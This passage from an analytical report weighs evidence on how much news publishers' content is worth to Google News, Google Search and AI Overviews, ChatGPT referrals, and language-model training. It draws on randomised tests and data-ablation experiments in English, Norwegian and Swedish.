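Researchers have also studied what happens when Google News adds links. In 2009, the French edition let users enter a postcode to see local headlines. Athey and Mobius compared people who did this with similar people who did not. Chiou and Tucker cite Athey and Mobius's estimate that local news reading rose by more than 26 percent at first and was still up by more than 14 percent after eight weeks. Calzada and Gil cite increases of 13 percent in clicks from Google News to local outlets and 5 percent in direct visits to those outlets.

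People who entered a postcode may already have been growing more interested in local news, so the true effect could be smaller. The results are also provisional, since the Spanish study replaced the paper and the team was still updating the French analysis in 2021.

In June 2010, Google put a strip of local headlines on the front page of its US edition, so readers did not have to ask for them. George and Hogendorn (2020), in *Local News Online*, studied 36,876 households and found that heavy Google News users read 25 percent more local news after the change, but from a low base. An earlier version of the study (George and Hogendorn, 2013) found that the likelihood of a local news visit rose by only 4 to 6 percent. In the 2020 study, the links also led people to use a wider variety of outlets but did not lead them to read more news overall, so the local outlets' gains probably came partly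 from readers spending less time on other outlets.

### Dependence on visits and the value of text

These studies suggest that publishers depended on Google News more than it depended on any one of them. Axel Springer lost visits within two weeks of losing its snippets, while Google News kept its audience without AP. The imbalance was greatest for small and little-known outlets, at least in Spain, where they lost the most readers when they lost Google News.

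The studies also understate how much publishers depended on Google as a whole. Spanish newspapers still appeared in Google Search, and none of the studies measured what happens when an outlet disappears from it, as Belgium's newspapers briefly did.

The figures are also old, dating from 2009 to 2016, and the studies that tracked individual readers or panels mostly covered desktop computers. Google News also sent readers on to publishers, which AI answers seldom do.

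The AP case is the closest parallel for grounding. But Google News users could see a list of sources and choose another, while someone who reads a single AI answer may not notice that a fact is missing. If people kept using an AI product as much after a publisher withdrew, that would therefore be weaker evidence that the answers were as good as before.

The studies provide very little evidence about pretraining. None of these events took an article off the web, so a developer could have copied the same text before and after. Visits also don't measure how much a model learns from an article. A football result may get a million clicks and add almost nothing new, while a long article about land law that hardly anyone opens may contain vocabulary and reasoning that are rare elsewhere. To find out what it would lose without such articles, a developer has to train one model with them and another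 without.

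## Search experiments: results without news and results with AI summaries

The studies of Google News relied on disputes and redesigns that happened to change what some readers saw. Google can make such changes deliberately for randomly chosen users. In late 2024, it hid European news from some users to measure what the news was worth to its business. In 2026, two researchers studied the publishers' side by hiding Google's AI summaries from some users and counting how many more visits other websites received. Both experiments assigned users at random, so neither needs a comparison country or a matched group of readers.

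### Google Search without European news

From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, Google removed 13,409 press domains from Search, Google News and Discover, its feed of suggested articles, for 1 percent of users in Italy, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Croatia. The domains belonged to publishers in the European Economic Area that had, or might have, a claim under the EU's press publishers' right. Another 1 percent of users saw the usual results.

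Liu (2025), a director of economics at Google, reported the company's findings in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*. Each user stayed in the same group throughout. Clicks on the removed sites fell by at least 96 percent. The figures below compare the two groups from 4 to 31 January, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets to show the plausible range of the true effect.

| Google service | Change in daily users (percent) | Change in advertising revenue (percent) |
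|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.77 (−0.97 to −0.58) | +0.02 (−0.48 to +0.52) |
| Discover | −5.47 (−5.77 to −5.16) | −2.03 (−3.16 to −0.91) |
| Google News | +1.54 (−0.55 to +3.62) | carries no advertising |
| All Google services, weighted by profit margin | not measured | −0.03 (−0.49 to +0.43) |

Google lost a small share of its search users and no measurable search revenue. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025) explained that people kept coming to Google for other tasks, such as booking a flight, and gave up only searches that earned Google little or nothing.

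The best estimate of the effect on revenue is zero, but the interval runs from a loss of €4.8 million to a gain of €5.2 million on every €1 billion of search advertising. The largest loss in that range is under half a percent of revenue, while Australia's levy is 2.75 percent of a platform's digital advertising revenue in the country. If the European result also holds in Australia, Google has little reason other than the law to pay that much there.

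Removing news hurt Discover more, probably because a feed of articles depends more on news than a search engine does. Users were still leaving when the test ended, and Liu projected an eventual fall of 7.3 percent. In Belgium, Discover lost about 10 percent of its users and 9 percent of its revenue. But it contributes little to Google's total revenue.

The count of daily users ignores how many searches each person makes, so someone who stopped looking for news on Google but still looked up train times would not show up as a loss. According to Liu, some people who found no news in Search typed "news" or "google news" instead, and in Spain the number of Google News users rose by about 12 percent, although Google had removed the same sites from Google News too.

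### Objections to Google's test

Duncan (2025), in *Why Google’s impressive value-of-news study has serious shortcomings*, accepts that Google ran the experiment competently but disputes Google's conclusions. Duncan is a former chief executive of the publisher Bauer Media.

Google removed only European publishers, so the test did not measure the value of all news. Users could still find American, British and Latin American news, and the sites that gained the most clicks included YouTube and Infobae, an Argentine news site. Infobae's gain suggests that some Spanish speakers accepted a foreign outlet in place of a Spanish one, as the commodity argument predicts. The comparison still roughly fits a negotiation under the EU's press publishers' right, because Google would keep these other sources even if every European publisher refused a licence.

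Google also did not tell users about the removal. Duncan argues that a permanent removal would be public, so newspapers would report it, people would change their habits, and rival search engines would promote their own news results. Apple and Samsung, which Google pays to make it the default search engine on their phones, might also object. Google replies that it kept the same people in the test for 11 weeks to give them time to adjust, and stopped only when search use and advertising revenue had levelled off. That addresses how quickly individuals adapt, but a secret test on 1 percent of users cannot show how competitors or phone makers would respond.

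Two of the criticisms are weaker. One is that the test ran through Black Friday and Christmas, when Google earns a lot from shopping, but both groups went through the same season and the published figures come from January. Duncan also likens the test to removing one leg from a centipede, which is misleading because each person in the test group lost all the European press sites, not 1 percent of them.

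Duncan's point about dominance is more serious. A company that can make its product worse without losing revenue shows a classic sign of dominance. Google is the default on almost all smartphones, so a user who can't find local news there may well return an hour later to look for a restaurant. The test measures how firmly people are tied to Google as well as how much they value news. This matters a great deal to a competition authority, but it does not worsen Google's outside option.

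Finally, Google designed the test, chose the countries and blacked out parts of the charts it published. Google says that it first ran a trial with no changes, which showed that the two groups were comparable, and that Coalfire, an outside assessor, later confirmed the set-up and calculations. Such an audit doesn't cover the choice of countries. The test left out Germany and France, although by Duncan's figures they have a larger share of the EU's digital advertising market than the eight test countries combined. According to Tobitt (2025), in *Google says experiment shows news has ‘no measurable impact’ on ad revenue*, Google had meant to include France but held back because of the French competition case.

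Duncan concludes that a publisher acting alone has "no leverage". Removing 13,409 domains barely changed Google's revenue, so removing a single domain will not affect it.

### What advertising revenue can show about news in an AI product

Advertising revenue is a reasonable measure of what Google's search business would lose if European publishers withdrew their links. Google counted revenue from all of a user's searches, so the figure includes indirect effects. If people who came for the news had usually stayed to shop, removing news from the results should have reduced revenue.

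Google's test is a much poorer measure of what news is worth to an AI product. Google removed news links from results pages but left its AI models unchanged, so the test has no bearing on training. A search engine can also answer news questions badly and still earn money from other searches, such as those for hotels. If poor news answers drive away a chatbot subscriber, the company loses the whole fee, including what that person would have paid for help with writing or programming. Subscribers may also find it easier to switch chatbots than to give up Google.

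AI models cited journalism 49 percent of the time when people asked about recent information, according to an analysis by Muck Rack, a public-relations software company, reported in Columbia Journalism Review. But such questions may be a small part of chatbot use. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) recorded the conversations of 308 American Chrome users. In two-thirds of the conversations, users sought information. Only about 4 percent of those conversations were requests for a plain fact, and most were requests for an explanation or a summary. Some of the explanations may have concerned the news.

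A developer could learn more by copying Google's method and removing news from a chatbot's searches for a random group of users. It would then count wrong answers as well as cancelled subscriptions, because users may not notice the errors.

### Google results with and without AI summaries

In May 2024 Google began showing all its American users AI Overviews, summaries that its software writes from several web pages and usually places above the ordinary links. Publishers say these summaries satisfy readers who would otherwise visit their sites. Google says the summaries help people find useful pages and the remaining clicks are higher quality.

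Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested these claims on 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each participant installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026, and the extension assigned them to one of three groups:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension deleted each overview and moved the links up to fill the gap.
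- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

Over 95 percent of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed.

PPC Land reports the results from the June 2026 revision. When Google produced an overview, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites, while people for whom the extension hid it made 0.62. The overview reduced clicks by 39.8 percent and raised the share of searches that ended without a visit to another site from 54 to 73 percent. On searches without an overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

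Overviews appeared on about 41 percent of searches, so total visits fell by less than 39.8 percent. In the April version of the paper, people made 0.52 clicks per search with overviews switched on and 0.64 with them hidden, a loss of about 19 percent across all searches. People searched about as often either way, so they did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87 percent of them. Hiding one of these raised clicks by 88 percent, while hiding one further down made no difference. Position may not fully explain this, since Google's software chooses where overviews go and may put them lower down for different kinds of question. The loss of clicks was clear for searches seeking information, but not for those meant to reach a particular site or buy something. Someone who types "Le Monde"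 into Google is probably going to Le Monde whatever the summary contains, so outlets with loyal readers have some protection.

Agarwal and Sen found no support for Google's claim about quality. When the extension hid the overviews, the extra visits lasted as long as other visits and were no more likely to end within ten seconds or with a press of the back button. Both groups rated Google equally well for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. This makes it harder to argue that publishers lost visits because readers got something better, although a five-point rating scale could miss a few seconds saved on each search.

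In AI Mode, people made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for Google as usual. But many people redirected to AI Mode left the group or got around the redirection, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. People in the group also rated AI Mode more than a point lower for satisfaction, so people may not accept a fully conversational search as readily as they have accepted the summaries.

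The experiment counted visits to websites of every kind, so the loss for news sites could be larger or smaller. It also left out phones. Estimates from studies without random assignment vary widely. According to Fortune, Pew Research Center found that people who saw a summary clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of cases, and people who saw none did so nearly twice as often. Google called Pew's method flawed. PPC Land cites two marketing firms' estimates that clicks fell by about 60 percent, but those firms could not separate the effect of the summaries from other changes at Google.

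Publishers also report losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a Digital Content Next survey in which premium publishers' visits from Google Search fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews launched two years into that period, so they can't have caused all of the fall.

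### Visits to Wikipedia and from ChatGPT

A summary can easily restate the facts in a Wikipedia article, as it can those in a news report. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German versions and, separately, their French versions. Google introduced AI overviews in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until after the study period ended that December. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 percent relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the paper estimated the loss at about 15 percent.

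The fall was probably larger among people who could see overviews, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by 12 to 14 percent. That estimate is probably too high, since other countries also got overviews later in 2024. Even so, the 5 percent figure probably overstates the gap with the 19 percent loss that Agarwal and Sen found across all searches.

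ChatGPT is now also large enough to matter to publishers. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only ChatGPT requests that triggered a web search. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied how often ChatGPT users click through to other websites, using browsing records from a panel of American households with desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. They grouped page loads of the same conversation into one session unless they were more than an hour apart, and counted a click when the browser recorded that a visitor had come from ChatGPT.

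People clicked through to another website in 5.4 percent of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of 61.7 million Google searches. Over the ten months, 74 percent of households that used ChatGPT never clicked through from it. The comparison slightly overstates the difference between the two as search tools, because many people use ChatGPT to draft a letter or fix a program and have no reason to visit a website. But it also understates the difference in another way, because one session can contain many questions while a Google search is a single question.

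The gap is much smaller in total visits. The panel recorded 168,111 visits from ChatGPT, or 0.41 per session, compared with 0.51 per Google search. Apparently a few sessions, perhaps research projects, produced many visits each. News sites probably got little of this traffic. The share of ChatGPT's clicks that went to ad-funded sites was 27.5 percentage points lower than their share of Google's, while reference works, software tools and academic sites did better.

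Chatbots can also reduce visits to publishers' sites by replacing Google searches. Shi and colleagues found that households made slightly more conventional searches when they started using ChatGPT, but after 20 to 30 weeks they made about 39 percent fewer than before, relative to households that started later. People choose when to start using a chatbot, so other changes in their lives could explain part of this drop. A better test came in February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Conventional searching did not change measurably overall, but it fell by 36 percent in households that had previously searched less.

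### Evidence that people still visit other sites

Gholami and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about the web as a whole. They followed 4,394 people who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024 and found that they visited more distinct websites afterwards. In browsing sessions where the 308 Chrome users used a search engine but no chatbot, they visited an average of 17.2 other sites per session if an AI Overview appeared and 12.1 if none did.

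This is consistent with the experiment. A browsing session often lasted almost two hours, and the more searches someone makes in that time, the more likely they are to see at least one overview and to visit many sites. The difference shrank to about two sites when Gholami and colleagues controlled for session length and for who was browsing. They also warn that people may turn to a chatbot when they start a complicated task, and that Google tends to show overviews for complicated questions. Random assignment avoids both problems, so Agarwal and Sen's result is better evidence of how summaries affect clicks. The study by Gholami and colleagues still raises the possibility that people spend the time they save on other sites, though this would help newspapers little if those sites were shops.

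Reddit, a discussion site, may have gained from the overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found that Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after overviews began to draw on them. Google licenses Reddit's data, and its overviews cite Reddit unusually often. People may also visit Reddit to take part in a discussion, which a summary cannot replace.

The losses may not keep growing. According to AdExchanger, among searches for terms that bring up an AI overview, the share ending without a click fell from over 45 percent in January 2025 to 38 percent in October. ChatGPT sent publishers' sites 1.2 billion visits between September and November, 52 percent more than a year earlier, but this did not offset their losses elsewhere.

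### What publishers lose by blocking AI crawlers

If AI services send few visits, publishers should lose little by blocking them. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tested this with 30 American newspaper sites. About three-quarters of the sites disallowed at least one of OpenAI's crawlers in their robots.txt files, mostly from mid-2023. They did so in different weeks, so Zhao and Berman could compare sites that had just blocked AI crawlers with sites that had not yet done so or never did.

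Visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks of blocking. Three sources of data gave similar estimates, but only one was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The least certain estimate came from a panel of human readers, with an interval from a loss of 15 percent to a gain of 2 percent. That uncertainty matters because the other two sources might count some automated visits, which blocking would remove without reducing the newspaper's readership. After about 20 weeks, the estimated loss was no longer statistically significant. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, the loss was concentrated in the 50 largest, and sites ranked below 100 showed no loss.

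Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This seems unlikely to have happened so fast, because blocking a crawler does not remove a newspaper from models already trained, and ChatGPT's search feature did not launch until October 2024, after the period they studied. They did check for earlier declines in visits and for other changes to the robots.txt files, and tests with made-up blocking dates produced no similar loss. Still, 30 newspapers is a small sample, so the 7 percent figure is best treated as a warning that blocking may reduce visits. The loss could be larger now that more people search through ChatGPT.

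Newspapers also responded by adding interactive elements to their pages. Their sites gained many more of these than retailers' sites did, while the amount of text grew no faster than on retailers' sites. This may make an outlet slightly harder to replace, because an interactive map is harder for a chatbot to restate than a paragraph.

### Whether refusing has become cheaper

Google News increased visits to websites, while AI Overviews reduced them. When Google News closed in Spain, its users viewed about 10 percent fewer pages on publishers' sites. When Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews, clicks rose by about two-thirds on the searches affected. In line with the economic models, publishers therefore now lose less by refusing an AI service that is separate from search and sends few visits, unless Zhao and Berman are right about the loss of visibility.

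An outlet still loses a lot by refusing AI use if it must also leave Google Search. In the earlier example, an outlet got visits worth 10 from Google Search and could ask at most 2 for the AI use of its articles. If overviews reduce those visits by 19 percent, they are still worth 8.1. Leaving would make sense only if visits fell by more than 80 percent.

The UK's competition authority has proposed giving publishers a right to refuse AI summaries while staying in Search, which would remove that obstacle. But Agarwal and Sen doubt that this right would bring the visits back. For every 1,000 searches that produce an overview, people make 370 clicks, compared with the 620 they would make without it. If one outlet refuses, Google can write the overview from other outlets' articles, and the 250 clicks are still lost. The outlet also loses any clicks from links inside the overview, although these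 supply only about 8 percent of all clicks. It could lose more if appearing in overviews helps a site's ranking in the ordinary results, but nobody outside Google can be sure whether it does.

Publishers would regain the 250 clicks only if so many outlets refused that Google could no longer write a useful overview. They would then gain visits even if Google never paid them, which gives them a reason to refuse together that they did not have with Google News. But Google's test suggests that it could do without overviews about news, since its search revenue did not measurably change when it removed almost all European press results for 1 percent of its users.

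## Training experiments: what models lose when news is removed

An ablation experiment measures what a source of text contributes to a model. A researcher trains one model with the source and another in the same way without it, then gives both the same tests. The difference in scores reflects an outlet's marginal value if only that outlet is removed, or the collective value of all outlets if every one is removed. This difference doesn't set a price, but a developer whose model does just as well without a newspaper has little reason to pay to train on it.

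Each comparison needs its own training run, so academic researchers have mostly used models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. They have also tended to remove or add many outlets at once. One newspaper makes up so little of the training data that its effect would probably be indistinguishable from random differences between runs.

### English-language models without news sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested what a developer loses by respecting opt-outs. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages selected for educational value. They then removed every site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, disallowed any AI crawler on a list that included those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They removed these sites' older pages too, even from years when the sites still allowed crawling.

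This filter removed 8 percent of the tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The 50 sites that lost the most pages included the BBC, The New York Times, The Washington Post and many medical and scientific sites. Fan and colleagues call the resulting difference in test scores the data compliance gap. To simulate a refusal by the whole news industry, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered collection, which took out roughly another 4 percent of the tokens.

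The researchers trained a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on each of the three collections. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, with other text replacing the news where it had been removed. The experiment therefore tests whether other text can substitute for news.

| Training collection | Average on ten general tests (percent) | Questions about New York Times articles (percent correct) |
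|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 27.3 |

The general tests show no loss from removing news. The filtered model's small lead comes from a single test, which requires working out whom a pronoun refers to. On the other nine tests, each of the three models averages between 41.1 and 41.4.

The choice of tests made this result likely. The tests cover subjects including school science, everyday physics and sentence completion, and few of the questions require information found only in news. Some tests are also too hard for models this small. On one test with five possible answers, all three models scored between 20 and 21 percent, about what they would get by guessing, so removing news could hardly have lowered their scores.

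A second set of tests, called Pinocchio, is more relevant because it covers both facts that have changed over time and political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Newspapers should help most with these two categories, but neither score fell, even after Fan and colleagues removed all 1,158 publishers.

Respecting opt-outs did make the model worse on facts from tables and lists, and worse at resisting claims that someone had altered to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models resist the altered claims. But the filter removed medical and scientific sites along with newspapers, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference.

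### Adding blocked sites late in training

A developer could also train on free text first and buy a licence later. Fan and colleagues simulated this by taking a model trained only on permitted text and adding text from one group of blocked sites in the last part of its training. They compared the result with a model that finished training on permitted text alone.

Adding ten news outlets, including the BBC and the Times, did not help the model answer questions based on Reuters articles. It scored 52.5 percent with the outlets and 52.9 percent without them. In a much longer run of 1.7 trillion tokens, it scored 64.6 percent with them and 65.1 percent without, so longer training on permitted text raised the score by about 12 points. Scores on facts that change over time rose by a little over a point when the outlets were included, but this may be random variation, because adding medical sites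 produced a similar rise in the shorter run.

Medicine was the exception. In the longer training run, adding blocked medical sites such as WebMD raised scores from 61.4 to 63.0 on biomedical research questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on health and science claims. Medical publishers' text may therefore be harder to replace than newspapers' text.

However, the blocked medical sites also had ten times as much text as the ten news outlets, which had only about 1 billion tokens in a collection of about 4.5 trillion. If the outlets kept that share, as the paper describes, the last 100 billion tokens of the longer run included about 20 million tokens of their articles. A developer that had paid for an archive could give it more weight or repeat it several times, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would help.

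### Articles that stay on other sites

Fan and colleagues think that removing news publishers had so little effect because much of their reporting was still available elsewhere. To check, they searched the unfiltered and filtered collections for runs of 50 words that also appeared on the Times's own pages. They found such runs in 0.354 percent of documents before filtering and 0.267 percent after, so documents containing Times text were still about three-quarters as common after the Times's site was removed. One blog, for example, had republished a Times article about a laboratory Google was setting up to study artificial intelligence with a quantum computer.

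Other outlets copy and reword newspaper reports, and encyclopedias summarise them. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses when publishers close their own sites to it. It does not test what would happen if nobody had reported the news, because the blog posts and many of the encyclopedia entries would then be missing too.

The last column of the table shows scores on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in Times articles. Fan and colleagues conclude that models lose some of this specific knowledge when developers respect opt-outs, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The filtered model scored 1.4 points lower, which is about the sampling error of a single score on a test of this length, and guessing would get 25 percent. A model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens of permitted text scored 30.2 percent, more than the unfiltered model, whose 100 billion training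 tokens included Times articles. More training on permitted text apparently made up for the missing Times articles.

Reprints are a poor substitute if the developer needs permission for the wording, so a stricter ablation would remove news articles wherever they appear. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *FlexOlmo*. They used software to sort web documents by type and left out everything it classified as a news article. They also excluded creative writing, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of the remaining text.

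This model scored 76.0 for writing news articles, as judged by another language model. Further training on 50 billion tokens of news raised the score only to 77.7, whereas further training on creative writing raised the score for poems from 47.8 to 67.5, and on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 8.2 to 53.1. A model can evidently learn to write like a journalist without training on much journalism. But this test is about writing, and a fluent article can still contain factual errors.

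FlexOlmo keeps what the model learns from each special collection in a separate module, which a developer can remove later without retraining. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. If developers adopted modules like these, a publisher could license its archive by the year, because it could withdraw the archive even after training.

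### Newspapers in Norwegian training text

Norwegian publishers agreed to let researchers measure the value of their work. In late 2023 their organisations told the government that they wanted compensation if developers trained models on that work, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to investigate. The library and two universities then trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters, in the Mímir project. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

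The project's base collection had 40 billion words, mostly from the web. It included 3.3 billion words of newspapers that were out of copyright or available under earlier agreements, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more newspapers. The extended collection had 82 billion words. It added 18 billion words of books and 9 billion words of newspapers that publishers controlled, along with more web text and other material.

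De la Rosa and colleagues tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped them into nine skills and added up the scores. A model trained from scratch on the base collection scored 414.0. Further training on the publishers' newspapers raised its score by 6.37 percent, to 440.4. Further training on books raised the score by 3.2 percent, but fiction alone lowered it by 1.4 percent.

The comparison behind the 6.37 percent figure is unfair because the newspaper model also had more training. In each training step, the model reads about 4 million tokens and adjusts its parameters. The base model stopped after 64,000 steps, while the newspaper model continued for another 10,000. De la Rosa and colleagues report no control model that spent those extra 10,000 steps on ordinary text from the base collection, so some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind.

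Extra training is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the fiction model also had 10,000 more steps and did worse than the base model. The newspaper model scored about 3 percent higher than the books model, which is a better comparison than the base model because it was trained for just as long. This suggests that newspapers are more useful than books for these tasks, but it doesn't show whether they are more useful than the same amount of extra web text.

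Two skills account for more than the whole increase from the newspapers. The score for Norwegian grammar and usage rose from 38.3 to 58.2, and the score for translation from 41.6 to 52.9. World knowledge hardly moved, from 41.1 to 41.6. Scores for truthfulness and fairness, reading comprehension, common sense and summarising all fell.

The base and extended models built from scratch were trained for the same number of steps, and the extended model scored 6.73 percent higher. But its added data included books and more web text as well as newspapers, so the comparison can't isolate the contribution of newspapers.

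The gain nearly vanished when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English text. It scored 480.3 after further training on the base collection and 483.0 after further training on the extended collection, an increase of 0.6 percent. This too is the combined effect of books, newspapers and web text, and the project did not train a version of Mistral's model on newspapers alone.

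De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gain. Mistral had already trained its model on so much text that adding more of any kind may have made little difference. Or the training data may already have included similar books and articles, which outsiders can't check because Mistral has not disclosed that data. Either way, most developers of a Norwegian chatbot would start from an existing model, so the 0.6 percent result is more relevant to their decision.

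At the end of the project, some rights-holders who had seen the results objected to the public release of models trained on their newspapers, even though earlier agreements had covered those texts. The researchers removed about a billion words of newspapers from the base collection and trained new models, which performed about as well as the old ones. More than 2 billion words of other newspapers remained, so we would expect this result if each publisher's marginal value is low.

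### Reconciling the English and Norwegian results

The two studies have different headline figures, but in both, newspapers made almost no difference to scores on tests of general knowledge. The Norwegian gain came from grammar and translation. An English model has so much other English text that it can learn the language without newspapers.

How much a model loses without news probably depends most on how much other text it is trained on. Fan and colleagues replaced about 4 percent of a huge English collection with similar English text. The Norwegian newspapers added 9 billion words to a collection of 40 billion that also contained Swedish, Danish, Icelandic, English and computer code. When training started from Mistral's model, which had already been trained on a large amount of other text, the gain from the newspapers almost disappeared.

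Free text is also scarcer in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) describes what it calls the largest collection of openly licensed German text. The collection, which includes some news, has 154.6 billion tokens. That is large for a research dataset but about a hundredth of the 15 trillion tokens in some recent training runs. Norwegian has far fewer speakers than German and presumably much less free text. A publisher in a small language therefore competes with fewer substitutes, at least if developers want a model that writes the language well.

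*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the Norwegian study, and the researchers point out the contrast. They trained English models with 1.7 billion parameters, most of them on a single type of web text. The model trained only on news averaged 41.8 percent on nine general tests, compared with 45.7 percent for a model trained on an unfiltered mixture. Instructions, descriptions and opinion pieces all produced better models than news did.

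That experiment shows that models trained only on news do poorly, but it doesn't measure what news adds to a mixture. A more relevant test added narrative text, a category that includes news and blogs, to the best mixture, and the average fell slightly, from 47.5 to 47.2 percent. The good result for opinion is some evidence against the Enders Analysis forecast that opinion pieces would sell for less than hard news, although most of the opinion text here probably came from reviews and blogs, not newspaper columnists.

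The best evidence in publishers' favor comes from Sweden. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued training Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on articles from Bonnier News, where Borggren works. The archive covers 1991 to 2026 and includes national, local and financial newspapers as well as magazines. Removing duplicates and poor-quality pages left 14.6 million articles, or 8.5 billion tokens.

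The model's score rose from 20.6 to 42.2 on a test of facts about Sweden that Kunz had built for a separate paper, and from 60.1 to 71.4 on general-knowledge quizzes from one of Bonnier's publications. But its average on a standard set of Swedish tests fell slightly, from 58.7 to 57.4. The standard tests alone would have made the archive look worthless, and the English and Norwegian studies may have missed similar gains in local knowledge.

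The Swedish study shows that a model can gain local knowledge late in training, even after it has processed a great deal of text, but it doesn't prove that Bonnier's articles are hard to replace. About 30 percent of the training text was other material, including Swedish text from sources such as Wikipedia, and in trials with a smaller model this addition also improved the quiz scores. Borggren and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of Swedish text without news. A competing publisher's archive might also have given the model most of the same facts.

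### Larger models trained on permitted text

Two recent projects trained larger models entirely on text they believed they were allowed to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Few commercial newspapers use open licences. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power but on unlicensed text.

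Llama 1 and 2 were released in 2023 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. The comparison shows that a developer could have matched them without publishers' permission, but it doesn't show that a developer could match today's best models that way.

The larger test is Apertus, a Swiss project that includes several of the researchers who measured the data compliance gap. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. As in the smaller experiment, they applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older copies of web pages. They report that the models come close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, and match or beat some models whose makers do not disclose their training data.

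No second Apertus model was trained with the blocked sites included, so Apertus is not an ablation experiment. Its scores, good or poor, could reflect its training methods rather than the missing sites. Its training data also still contains articles from news sites that did not opt out.

Borggren and colleagues also tested the smaller Apertus model alongside Ministral 3, which provides a useful outside comparison. Apertus was 10 points behind on the standard Swedish tests (48.7 against 58.7) and about 2 points behind on facts about Sweden, but slightly ahead on the newspaper quizzes (61.1 against 60.1). Missing news would be expected to lower scores most on the quizzes and facts, so the larger gap on the standard tests suggests that Apertus was weaker for other reasons.

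A larger model could lose either more or less than a small one when news is removed from the training data. Larger models retain more details from articles, so they have more to lose. On the questions about Times articles, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models scored 24.4 percent at 0.5 billion parameters and 36.4 percent at 7 billion, and OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o scored 89.8 percent.

However, large models are usually trained on more text, in which the same fact appears in more places. GPT-4o's high score doesn't show that it learned the answers from the Times, and a capable model may also be able to infer some of them. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would grow with model size.

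### One report of a fact or every report

General test scores can hide a loss of particular facts. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that removed documents relevant to chosen facts from models' training text. This made the models less likely to learn those facts but did not always prevent it. The search may have missed some relevant text, or the models may have inferred the facts from other training text.

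*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) adds a control for the amount of text. In one experiment the researchers removed all the Persian text that named the subject of a fact. In the control they removed a similar amount of text but left the evidence for the fact in place, and accuracy hardly changed. Knowledge of a fact apparently depends on whether some evidence for it remains rather than on how many pages the developer removes.

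In the mayoral election example, a model could therefore still learn the result if one outlet withdrew, but probably not if a developer removed all ten reports and every page that repeats them. If only one newspaper published an investigation and nobody repeated it, the investigation disappears from the training text when that newspaper withdraws.

Repetition also affects how well a model learns, so nine remaining reports may be slightly less useful than ten. For a fact with only two or three reports, losing one could matter. None of these studies varied the number of outlets that reported the same event, which would be the most direct way to measure how quickly marginal value falls as outlets overlap.

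The commodity argument is only that AI developers can do without any single outlet. Fan and colleagues' result is worse for publishers, because their model scored no lower on tests of general ability in English even when they removed 1,158 publishers from its training data. If that also holds for commercial models, English-language publishers would gain very little from bargaining collectively over pretraining.

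News may be worth somewhat more than these tests suggest, for two reasons. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may pay for improvements too small for the tests to detect. It may also want knowledge that matters to particular customers, such as the history of a region or an industry. The Swedish experiment suggests that publishers can make their best case by offering this kind of knowledge and demonstrating its value with tests of local or specialist facts.

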